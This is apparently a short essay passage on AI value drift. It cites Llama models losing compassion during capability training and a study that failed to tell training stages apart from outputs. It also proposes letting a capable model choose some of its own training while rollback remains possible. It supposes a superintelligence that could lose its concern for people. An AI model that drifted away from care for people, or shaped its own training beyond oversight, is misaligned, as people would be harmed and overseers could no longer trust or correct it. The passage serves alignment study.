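A superintelligence might lose a value even if it wants to keep it. The Llama models lost compassion while being trained to answer questions or write code, and a system that trained itself to be a better engineer could accidentally lose its concern for people in the same way. To prevent this, it would have to measure its own values before and after each change. Northen and Wang tried three ways of telling from a model's outputs which version had received the most training, and none worked. A superintelligence could examine its own workings much more closely than they could, but it would still need to know what to look for.

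Models this small also can't show what happens when a mind reflects on its values and decides whether to keep them. A model that slips into gibberish when asked about a homeless man can't work out whether compassion is a mistake. There is also a large gap between training a chatbot and having its values hold when it runs the world. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares this to training a network to recognise ordinary forks and then showing it a wooden one with two prongs, seen from below through a glass table.

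Researchers could bring these experiments closer to the case of a superintelligence by letting a capable model choose some of its own further training, then checking how it treats people and animals. They would need to do this while they could still restore the earlier version.
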